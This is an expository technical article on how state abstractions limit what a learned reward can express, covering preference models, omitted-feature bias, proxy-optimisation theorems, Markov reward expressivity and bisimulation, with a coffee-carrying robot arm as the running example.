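# Who chooses the state abstraction behind a learned reward

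## What is a state abstraction, and where does it enter a learned reward?

A state abstraction is a function that replaces a full description of a situation with a coarser one. For example, a map that marks towns but not streets puts every address in a town on the same dot. Machine-learning systems rely on abstractions because a full description, down to every pixel or joint angle, usually holds too much detail to learn from. However, an abstraction also removes some differences between situations.

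A state abstraction can cause a particular problem when a system learns a reward, a numerical score for how good a situation is, from what people show or tell it. The system computes the score from the abstract description, so two situations with the same description get the same score, even if people care a great deal about the difference. The person who picks the abstraction, or the training process that produces it, therefore limits what human feedback can teach, often before anyone has given any.

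### Decisions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts one step at a time. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines an MDP by six parts: a set of states (the possible configurations of the world), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1, and a probability for each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

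A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, as large as possible on average. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

In textbook problems, someone writes the reward down. Abel's first example is a grid of eleven squares where entering one square gives a reward of +1, entering another gives −1 and everything else gives 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which nobody knows how to write the reward. A simple formula for either tends to reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. The paper proposes learning the reward from people instead.

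### Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

One source of evidence is demonstration. A person performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward under which that performance would have been a sensible choice. People are inconsistent, so the standard model makes better behaviour more likely without making it certain. If ξ is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and R(ξ) its total reward, then

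P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ)).

The number β measures how reliably the person pursues the reward. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows their behaviour approaches the best possible.

The other common source is pairwise comparison, where a person looks at two trajectories and picks one. Here the standard model is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

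Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward, an algorithm adjusts the reward's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) covers both demonstrations and comparisons by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options under the same exponential rule.

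Comparisons can be enough to train a good policy. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 answers produced policies nearly as good as policies trained on the true reward. But a researcher had already written the true reward for each task as a simple function of distances, positions and velocities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where people care about something the system's inputs leave out.

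### Abstractions, cells and merging

A ground state is a full description of the situation. A state abstraction φ maps each ground state s to a coarser description φ(s). The ground states that φ maps to the same description form a cell, and merging two states means putting them in the same cell.

Abel's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. On a grid N squares wide and M squares long there are N × M ground states, but sideways position has no bearing on getting out. An abstraction can keep only the distance along the hall, which leaves M cells, each one a full row of squares. This merge does no harm. (One formal test for harmless merging, bisimulation, compares the rewards and transitions of the merged states.)

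The same definition covers much less tidy cases. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) surveys abstractions that range from simple groupings of states to the internal representations of deep networks, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats lists of human-readable yes-or-no concepts as another kind. A list of measurements is also an abstraction, since inputs that share an output form a cell, however many or few they are.

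A reward learned on top of an abstraction has the form

r(s) = g(φ(s)),

where g is the scoring function. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then r(s₁) = r(s₂) for every possible g. When engineers fix φ in advance, human feedback can change only g. When they train φ and g together, feedback shapes both, within whatever the network's inputs and design allow.

### A robot arm with a cup of coffee

A small example from robotics makes this concrete. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a seven-jointed arm that carries a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a person. Four features, or measured aspects of the state, matter for the task:

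- the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop
- the height of the hand above the table
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the person
- how upright the cup is

The reward is a weighted sum, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values for state s and w holds one weight per feature. A trajectory's reward is the sum of r(s) over its states.

If an engineer leaves out the distance to the person, two arm positions with the same laptop distance, height and tilt fall in one cell, even if one puts the cup 20 centimetres from the person and the other puts it a metre away. Two paths that differ only in that distance have equal total rewards. Bradley-Terry then assigns each answer a probability of one half whatever the weights, even if a thousand raters all prefer the path farther from the person. Real pairs of paths usually differ in other ways too, and fitting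 can then attribute the raters' preference to a recorded feature that happened to vary with distance to the person.

Even after a feature is on the list, its formula merges states that have the same feature value. The laptop feature in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) equals max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance to the laptop in metres. Its value is 0.2 at 10 centimetres but zero at both 31 centimetres and two metres, so it does not distinguish between those last two positions. The formula deliberately leaves out height, because the feature was meant to keep the cup from passing over the laptop at any height. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the feature for the person penalises movement in front of them more than movement at their side, whereas a plain distance feature would treat the two alike at the same distance. The decision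 to include the distance to the person therefore still leaves several formulas to choose from, which merge different states.

### From the world to the score

A robot's reward is computed in several stages, and different people usually control them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe the sequence formally in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. The world is in some state, sensors produce observations of it, a representation φ condenses the observations, and a reward function scores the result.

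The first stage is choosing the sensors. Whoever builds or buys the hardware decides whether the arm has a depth camera, a microphone or a thermometer. If nothing on the robot measures temperature, the later stages can at best rely on a guess about whether the coffee is scalding.

Next, engineers preprocess the raw signals into variables. *Masked IRL* (2025) reduces a similar scene to 19 numbers: twelve for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position and one for the height of the table. These numbers don't include the direction the person is facing. Unless the person always faces the same way, nobody can compute the front-versus-side feature from them, and an engineer who later writes features may never notice that this information is missing.

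The features or the encoder come next. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns input into a representation. Engineers have traditionally written the list of features, but language models now do some of this work. The method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) prompts a language model for one new feature at a time, giving it the features already found. *Masked IRL* has a language model judge which of the 19 numbers matter for an instruction such as staying close to the table. With an encoder, the designer chooses the size of the representation and a proxy task for training it, such as reconstructing the camera image, and training determines what the representation keeps. Bobu and colleagues remark that this replaces one kind of handcrafting with another. Reward models for chatbots usually add a small scoring layer to an existing language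 model, so much of their φ comes from that model's earlier training.

The scoring function g comes last. An engineer picks its form, which may be a weighted sum or a small network, and human feedback sets its parameters. In a system with handwritten features, this is the only stage controlled by the people who give feedback.

All of these stages together make up the abstraction that limits the reward. A later stage can merge states that an earlier one kept apart, but it cannot reliably separate states that an earlier one merged. A person giving feedback judges the scene by what they see and what they think matters, but the algorithm treats the answer as if it were based on the robot's φ. A reward can also depend on things the person cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint forces from the standard rewards for their simulated robots because people watching video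 clips could not see those forces.

### The policy has an abstraction of its own

The policy also acts on a description of the world, which may differ from the one the reward uses. Christiano and colleagues trained two separate networks, one to choose actions and one to predict reward. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), the policy maps camera images to actions, while the reward depends on a visual representation of those images that the designers must choose separately.

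Most of the theory of state abstraction in reinforcement learning concerns the policy's input. An agent that receives φ(s) instead of s cannot tell some states apart, a problem Starre and colleagues discuss as perceptual aliasing. They warn that an algorithm that ignores it can end up with a policy far from the best one. Abel measures the value lost through abstraction as the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that uses only abstract states, with both scored by the original problem's reward.

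The two kinds of failure look different on the coffee robot. Suppose the reward includes distance to the person but the policy's input does not. The arm cannot steer by the person's position, so it sometimes passes too close, and its score drops when it does. An engineer watching the training curve might notice. Now suppose the policy's camera images show the person but the reward leaves out the distance. The arm has the information it needs to keep clear, but training does not reward it for using that information. A path that brushes past the person's shoulder scores as well as a wide one, or better if it is shorter. Abel's measure would not reveal this fault if computed with the learned reward, because that reward does not penalise passing too close. Guarantees that an abstraction preserves good behaviour also take the reward as given, so they do not carry over to the reward's abstraction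 without further argument.

### Three reasons the arm might pass too close

If the arm passes too close to something, a faulty abstraction is only one possible cause, and the fix depends on the cause.

The reward may have the right feature but the wrong weight, in which case ordinary feedback is enough to correct it without changing φ. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that already has a distance-to-vase feature. In a new environment, the person wants more space around the vase than during training and pushes the robot's arm away. The algorithm finds that its existing features can explain the push, so it raises the weight on distance to the vase.

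Or the feature may be underspecified, which means that φ records it but the teaching never settled its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone who demonstrates the coffee task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and who therefore passes the laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own reliability βᵢ, so that

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ)).

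If βᵢ is zero for the laptop feature, its term vanishes and every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. A person who does not care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) and a person who cares but was not attending to it (βᵢ = 0) produce the same data. Asking the person questions can separate the two cases because φ already contains the feature. In the later coffee-arm experiments, Merker and colleagues chose comparisons that targeted the unsettled features. Across 20 simulated configurations, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% on average after five answers, and a study with twelve human participants also found a clear improvement.

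Such questions don't help when a feature has been omitted. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want cups carried close to the table, when the robot's model of what people might want doesn't include distance to the table. In their view, a designer who picks a class of reward functions implicitly assumes that some member of the class matches what the person wants. Since no member does here, the algorithm can only treat the push as noise or attribute it to a feature unrelated to the table. More pushes would leave it with the same two options, so somebody has to change φ.

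## What can a reward no longer express once states are merged?

A reward of the form r(s) = g(φ(s)) gives the same value to every state that φ puts in the same cell, so more feedback cannot restore a feature that φ omits. If φ sorts a million ground states into twelve cells, choosing g means choosing twelve numbers, whether g is a weighted sum or a large network. Feedback on all million states can change only those numbers.

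A true reward is realizable, meaning that some g reproduces it exactly, only if people value all the states in each cell equally. If two states in one cell are worth different amounts, a and b, any score they share is off by at least |a − b|/2 for one or both of them.

The limit carries over to behaviour. A policy's expected total reward is

Σ g(c) × (expected discounted number of visits to cell c),

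summed over all cells. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore tie for every g, however differently they behave inside the cells. A merged difference can still count indirectly if it affects what happens next. Suppose scalding coffee makes people flinch and spill it, and φ records spills but not temperature. A policy that can sense temperature may then learn to avoid scalding coffee. It does so only because of the spills, and a burn without a spill still costs it nothing.

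### A cell with one good state and one bad one

Suppose a cell holds two states, one worth +2 and the other −8. During data collection the first turns up 95% of the time and the second 5%. People score each state they see, and the algorithm fits the scores by least squares. The best single number for the cell is then the average:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−8) = 1.5.

More data brings the estimate closer to 1.5 but not to either true value. The mean squared error within the cell cannot fall below 4.75.

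The average of 1.5 is accurate as long as the mix stays at 95 to 5, but a policy trained on this reward can change the mix. Suppose the effort penalty is 0.5 for reaching the good state and 0.2 for reaching the bad one. Under the learned reward, the good state nets 1.0 and the bad one 1.3, so training favours the bad one. The true reward is then −8 on every visit, while the learned reward is still 1.5. A partial shift also lowers the cell's true average. If the bad state makes up a share p of visits, that average is 2 − 10p, which reaches zero at 20%.

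Pairwise comparisons can hide the bad state better than numerical scores do. Suppose people compare states from this cell with a reference state worth 0, and answer as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. They prefer the +2 state 88% of the time and the −8 state almost never, so they prefer the cell's states in about 84% of comparisons. The single score that matches this rate is about 1.63. If the bad state were worth −80, the least-squares score would drop to −2.1, but the comparison score would stay at about 1.63 because the bad state already loses almost every comparison.

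A familiar harmful reward error is a high score for a bad output, since maximising the score can lead straight to that output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a second kind, which matters when the merged cell does not have the highest score. It can arise in policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training can stall near a bad output if that output starts out more probable than the best one and its score lies between the policy's current average and the best output's score. A score of 1.5 could do this even if the reward correctly gives the best output a 5.

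### How a missing feature distorts the recorded ones

With a weighted sum of features, the damage spreads to weights that would otherwise have been right. Suppose the true reward is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the system records only x₁. Least squares then gives x₁ the weight

ŵ₁ = Cov(x₁, R) / Var(x₁) = w₁ + w₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁) = w₁ + w₂δ,

where δ is the average change in x₂ for each unit of x₁ in the training data. Statisticians call the extra term, w₂δ, omitted-variable bias.

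Suppose the coffee arm's true reward has a weight of 1 per metre of distance from the laptop and 3 per metre of distance from the person. In the training scenes the person sits beside the laptop, so moving the hand one metre farther from the laptop also takes it 0.8 metres farther from the person, on average. A learned reward that includes only laptop distance gives it a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. This works well in those scenes because distance to the laptop stands in for distance to the person. If the person then moves to the other side of the table, each metre away from the laptop brings the hand 0.8 metres closer to them. The learned reward still rises by 3.4 per metre, while the true reward falls by 1.4.

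If the two features had been uncorrelated in training, δ would have been zero and the laptop weight correct. The person's distance would have looked like random noise in the scores. (In the Bradley-Terry model such noise has a side effect: it shrinks the recorded weights towards zero, as if people were less reliable than they are.)

Ordinary testing does not reveal the leak, because held-out data from the same scenes has the same correlation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once reinforcement learning optimises it. One cause it describes is the problem with the coffee arm, where the learner cannot observe a feature that the true reward depends on.

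For language models, the length of an answer can play the same role as the laptop distance. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder because it correlates with the qualities people want, and annotators tend to favour longer answers regardless of those qualities. A reward model that relies on length can then do almost perfectly on held-out data and still give misleading rewards to the language model trained on it. The encoder may have merged padded answers with thorough ones of the same length, or it may keep them apart while g puts too much weight on length. The symptom alone doesn't show which fault is present, and more comparisons can fix only the second.

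Selection alone can also break the correlation between a proxy (the measure a system optimises) and the true goal, because picking the highest-scoring options favours those whose scores are too high by mistake. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses how the correlation changes under such selection. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation among top-scoring options falls to zero, and further optimisation is useless. If extreme errors become more common still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

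### When recorded and omitted attributes share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes another way optimisation can break the link, even without random error. In its model, a person's utility U(s) rises with each of L attributes of the world. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. In the terms used here, φ keeps those J attributes and merges all states that differ only in the rest.

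Their example is a system that ranks online content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being. True utility, the sum of all four, starts at 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. True utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

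Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising. The argument applies to every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, so adjusting g within that class does not prevent this outcome.

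Reaching the floor is not always disastrous, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. It requires that, ignoring the floors, the set of states that satisfy the budget and are worth at least u is compact for every utility level u. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or brings utility below u. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy ends at or below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

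Compactness is easier to picture in terms of sensitivity, the paper's term for the extra utility from an attribute per unit of extra cost. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, and an attribute's marginal cost never gets arbitrarily close to zero. Falling sensitivity is a form of diminishing returns. The ranking system keeps increasing revenue long after another unit of it has become worth less than the diversity it displaces.

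### Which conditions do the work?

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose two features, x and y, cannot fall below 0 and must satisfy the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3), with utility 6, and a slight gain for one that starts at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish harm from benefit.

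Compactness also fails whenever utility has a lower limit. Yet applying an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends to x + y leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the world that starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off.

The best outcome can set an omitted feature to its minimum. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy drives x to its minimum, which also maximises true utility. Each unit of budget is worth twice as much when spent on y as on x, and because returns don't diminish, this is true however much has already been moved to y.

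Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature start above its floor and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor be worse than the starting state. The start at (3, 3) satisfies this condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not. Together with the theorem about floors, Actual Balance immediately implies a loss, so it comes close to assuming the conclusion. But it does turn an abstract condition into a question people can ask about a real system, namely whether losing this feature entirely would outweigh everything the freed resources could provide.

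The shared budget matters more than either condition because the argument about floors depends on it. Suppose the coffee arm's reward penalises long paths and omits distance to the person. If keeping clear of the person takes a longer path, optimisation reduces clearance to shorten the path. If the clear path is just as short, the reward favours neither more nor less clearance. An omitted feature is therefore most at risk when protecting it uses time, money or effort that could otherwise improve something the reward does record.

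All these results describe where optimisation ends. They don't predict how soon the harm begins, and in the ranking example the first steps were an improvement.

### Protecting what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to stop the robot from changing any attribute the reward omits. If those attributes stay at their starting values, the designer can set the proxy equal to true utility with those values filled in, and every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But something in the system must still track the omitted attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it a hard problem to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

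Another remedy is to have the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, but this alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as its proxy gains require. If the person then puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, any efficient increase in the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state. The person picks a new set before the world moves too far from that state. This gives steady improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive.

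Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. The robot then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. Under the paper's assumptions, this process converges to the best feasible state.

In these interactive schemes, the person repeatedly changes φ. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute at some point and knowing how much each one currently matters, even though the proxy was used because measurement is difficult. He suggests the more modest approach of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. This only requires someone to notice whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be hard, since harm may appear late or have another cause, and the system must also allow people to switch it off.

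*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in a wider literature on limiting how strongly a system optimises. In the ranking example, a weaker optimiser might stop near the peak of 20, but nobody can locate that peak from the proxy without measuring diversity or well-being.

### When every attribute is present

Adding every missing attribute to the reward would fix the omissions, but the reward could still weight the attributes wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with all the attributes people care about but trade them off differently. Suppose people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b are nonnegative and add up to at most 10. The proxy is highest at a = 0, b = 10, which is worth 10 to people, while their own best point, a = 10, b = 0, is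 worth 20.

The general result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of points from which no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as optimisation strength increases without limit, expected human value ends at or below η for every optimisation method and every starting distribution. They prove that, for a bounded set of feasible states, an η-catastrophic proxy that includes all the attributes exists exactly when people value some point on the frontier at η or less.

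In their restaurant example, an agent with a fixed budget cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier extends to a point with many meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy that rises with both attributes is highest there. Still, optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, so the agent never wastes resources that could have improved one attribute without reducing the other. It can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible region has an unusual shape.

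Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies, under their conditions, to every proxy that omits an attribute. Cross and colleagues show only that at least one proxy that includes every attribute is bad. A wrong trade-off is also easier to repair than an omission, since comparisons between different mixes of meals and satisfaction can correct it.

Cross and colleagues also drop attributes and ask how many states a proxy must get wrong before a catastrophe is possible. With finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, one wrong state is enough. Their example is a railway junction with four switch settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a 1.0 matches people's values in three of the four states, yet maximizing it leads to the crash. If people consider some states perfect, the proxy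 generally has to be wrong about all of those and one more. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted rate of disagreement, because the proxy only needs a narrow spike at the worst state. They note that such a spike is an unnatural construction, and that their theorems don't show how often training would produce one.

Merging states makes some disagreement certain, regardless of training. But even if the +2/−8 cell scored highest, it would not count as catastrophic under this definition, because an optimiser could settle on the +2 state. In the earlier example, the optimiser ended up in the bad state because that state was easier to reach.

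### Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

Even when φ merges no states, there are tasks that a Markov reward cannot express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, and perhaps the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

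Their simplest case has two states and two actions, a and b, and the task is to use each action exactly once. Suppose the agent passes through s₀ and then s₁. The good sequences are (a, b) and (b, a), and the bad ones are (a, a) and (b, b). The two good sequences have a combined return of

r(s₀, a) + γr(s₁, b) + r(s₀, b) + γr(s₁, a).

The two bad sequences together have the same four reward terms as the two good ones, so the two pairs have the same total return. No choice of rewards can therefore give both good sequences higher returns than both bad ones.

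A Markov reward also can't express the task of always moving in one direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves on every square, so any zigzag between them is optimal too. A single fixed policy is easier to express. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal.

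These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment and the task.

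Adding history to the state can fix both examples. On the grid, the state can include the direction of the first move, with a reward of 1 for each later move in that direction and 0 for any other. In the two-state task, the state can include the first action, with a reward for choosing a different second one. The original state was already an abstraction, because whoever defined it merged all the routes to each grid square and so decided that the route would not matter.

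Abel and colleagues warn that learning a reward over whole histories may be impractical because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length. A reward machine is a compromise that keeps only a small memory, which changes as events happen and determines which reward applies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, including this one, and conclude that none can express everything the others can while also being easy to optimise with current techniques. They also observe that many reward-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume a Markov reward by design, since the reward model scores one transition at a time.

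A reward that depends on history can also express attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A reward that adds up scores favours the gamble, which averages 5.5. A reward that depends on the whole trajectory could instead use the square root of the total, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average.

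A reward cannot express some goals even when it depends on the full history. Suppose someone wants a particular outcome to have a probability of at least 50% and is indifferent to anything higher. Subramani and colleagues prove that no score on complete trajectories can express this. A score that encourages the outcome must be higher for trajectories that contain it, so the average score keeps rising as the probability goes from 50% to 100%.

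## When is it safe to merge states?

Some merges lose only differences that matter to nobody, such as sideways position in the wide hallway. Researchers have developed several tests for harmless merging. Depending on the test, a merge must preserve how the world changes over time, the value of each action, or only which action is best. Most of these tests assume the reward is known, which is a problem when a system is still trying to learn it.

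### Lumpability

The simplest test, lumpability, applies to Markov chains, which have no actions or rewards. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It is lumpable if its states can be grouped so that the groups also behave as a Markov chain. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) gives this definition and cites a 1976 textbook by Kemeny and Snell for the general theory.

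Suppose a cup can be upright on the left of a table, upright on the right, or spilled. The two upright states can merge if the chance of a spill is 10% per step on both sides. They can't merge if it is 10% on the left and 30% on the right, because the chance of a spill from the merged state would then depend on which side the cup is on, and earlier events may help predict the side.

This condition, ordinary lumpability, concerns movement out of states. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) contrasts it with exact lumpability, which concerns movement into states and requires all states in a cell to have the same total rate of arrivals from each cell. Exact lumpability makes the states in a cell equally probable, so the cell with one state worth +2 and one worth −8 would have a constant average of −3. But a Markov chain describes the world under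 one fixed policy, and training changes the policy.

Lumpability doesn't tell anyone which differences are worth keeping. A single cell that holds every state always passes, since the system never leaves it.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation adds actions and rewards. In the definition that Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use, two states s₁ and s₂ may share a cell only if, for every action a,

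- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), the reward condition
- P(next state is in C | s₁, a) = P(next state is in C | s₂, a) for every cell C, the transition condition.

The transition condition is ordinary lumpability applied to each action separately.

A common planning method shows why this is enough. It starts with a guess f(s, a) at the long-run value of each action in each state, and repeatedly replaces the guess with

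R(s, a) + γ · E[max f(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If f gives merged states equal values, the two conditions ensure that the new guess does so too. The planner can therefore do the whole calculation on cells and never needs to look inside one. Chen and Jiang also prove the converse. If either condition fails, there is some guess that treats merged states alike but whose update does not.

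To find the coarsest bisimulation, an algorithm can start by grouping states with equal rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for delivering the cup and 0 for everything else. Bisimulation first separates states in which an action completes the delivery from all the others, then splits those groups by how easily the arm can get there. Consider two scenes with the arm in the same position, but with the person 20 centimetres from the hand in one and a metre away in the other. If the person sits still and never affects the arm's movement, bisimulation merges the two scenes, which is correct for this reward.

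Then suppose people's safety counts as well, and each step with the hand within 30 centimetres of the person reduces the reward by 0.5. The two scenes now fail the reward condition, so merging them is wrong, even though the arm, the person and the coffee behave exactly as before. Other scenes must be separated too, because those in which the next movement could bring the hand too close no longer have the same transitions as those in which it couldn't.

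### Five levels of merging

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier tests into a single hierarchy. The same researchers summarise it in a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Most levels of the hierarchy use the value Q(s, a), the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s. This value depends on how the agent acts afterwards, and Q* is the value if it then acts as well as possible.

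| Level | Merged states must share | What the merge can lose | Is the best plan on merged states always optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards and chances of reaching each cell, for every action | Details that affect neither | Yes |
| Values under all policies | Q for every action and every policy | When rewards arrive, and by what route | Yes |
| Optimal values | Q* for every action | How costly later mistakes would be | Yes |
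| Best action and its value | The best action and its Q* | How much worse the other actions are | Yes |
| Best action only | The best action | How good the situation is | No |

Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as an example of the model level, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats the model-level test as stricter than bisimulation, so bisimulation can merge more states.

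The second level can merge states with different immediate rewards. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and a state that gives a reward of 1 one step later are both worth 0.9 if the agent's actions make no difference. At the third level, two states may merge even if an agent that acts badly would do much worse from one of them, because Q* is the value of acting optimally after the first action.

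The bottom level can fail because a planner decides where to go by comparing how good each situation is. Suppose the coffee arm can go left around a vase, which keeps the cup full, or right, which spills half of it. In both cases the best next action is to put the cup down, which earns 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. If the two states are merged with equal weight, putting the cup down appears to earn 0.6 on either route, so the planner takes the right route if it is slightly shorter. A good policy still exists on the merged states, and Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still work.

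The choice of level also affects whether Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q from observed rewards, learns an optimal policy. It does at the top three levels. At the fourth, its estimates may not settle unless the agent explores in a fixed way, although the actions it ranks highest are still optimal. At the bottom level, it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with a small grid world. The agent has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour number and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while raising the colour carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. The optimal-values level drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for raising it. The next level drops the colour too, because raising it is never the best action. The bottom level also drops the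 vertical position, and planning with only the horizontal position gives a suboptimal policy.

In the colour example's grid world, an agent can behave optimally knowing only its position. But no function of position and action can reproduce the reward, because the penalty for raising the colour depends on the current colour. A merge below the model level can therefore preserve optimal behaviour while making the reward that defined it impossible to express as a function of the merged states and actions.

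An abstraction that satisfies the reward condition is enough for computing a reward, but it may leave out information a policy needs to choose actions. For example, a single bit that records whether the coffee has arrived determines the delivery reward, but a robot arm that sees only this bit cannot find its way to the table.

### The tests need the reward that learning is meant to find

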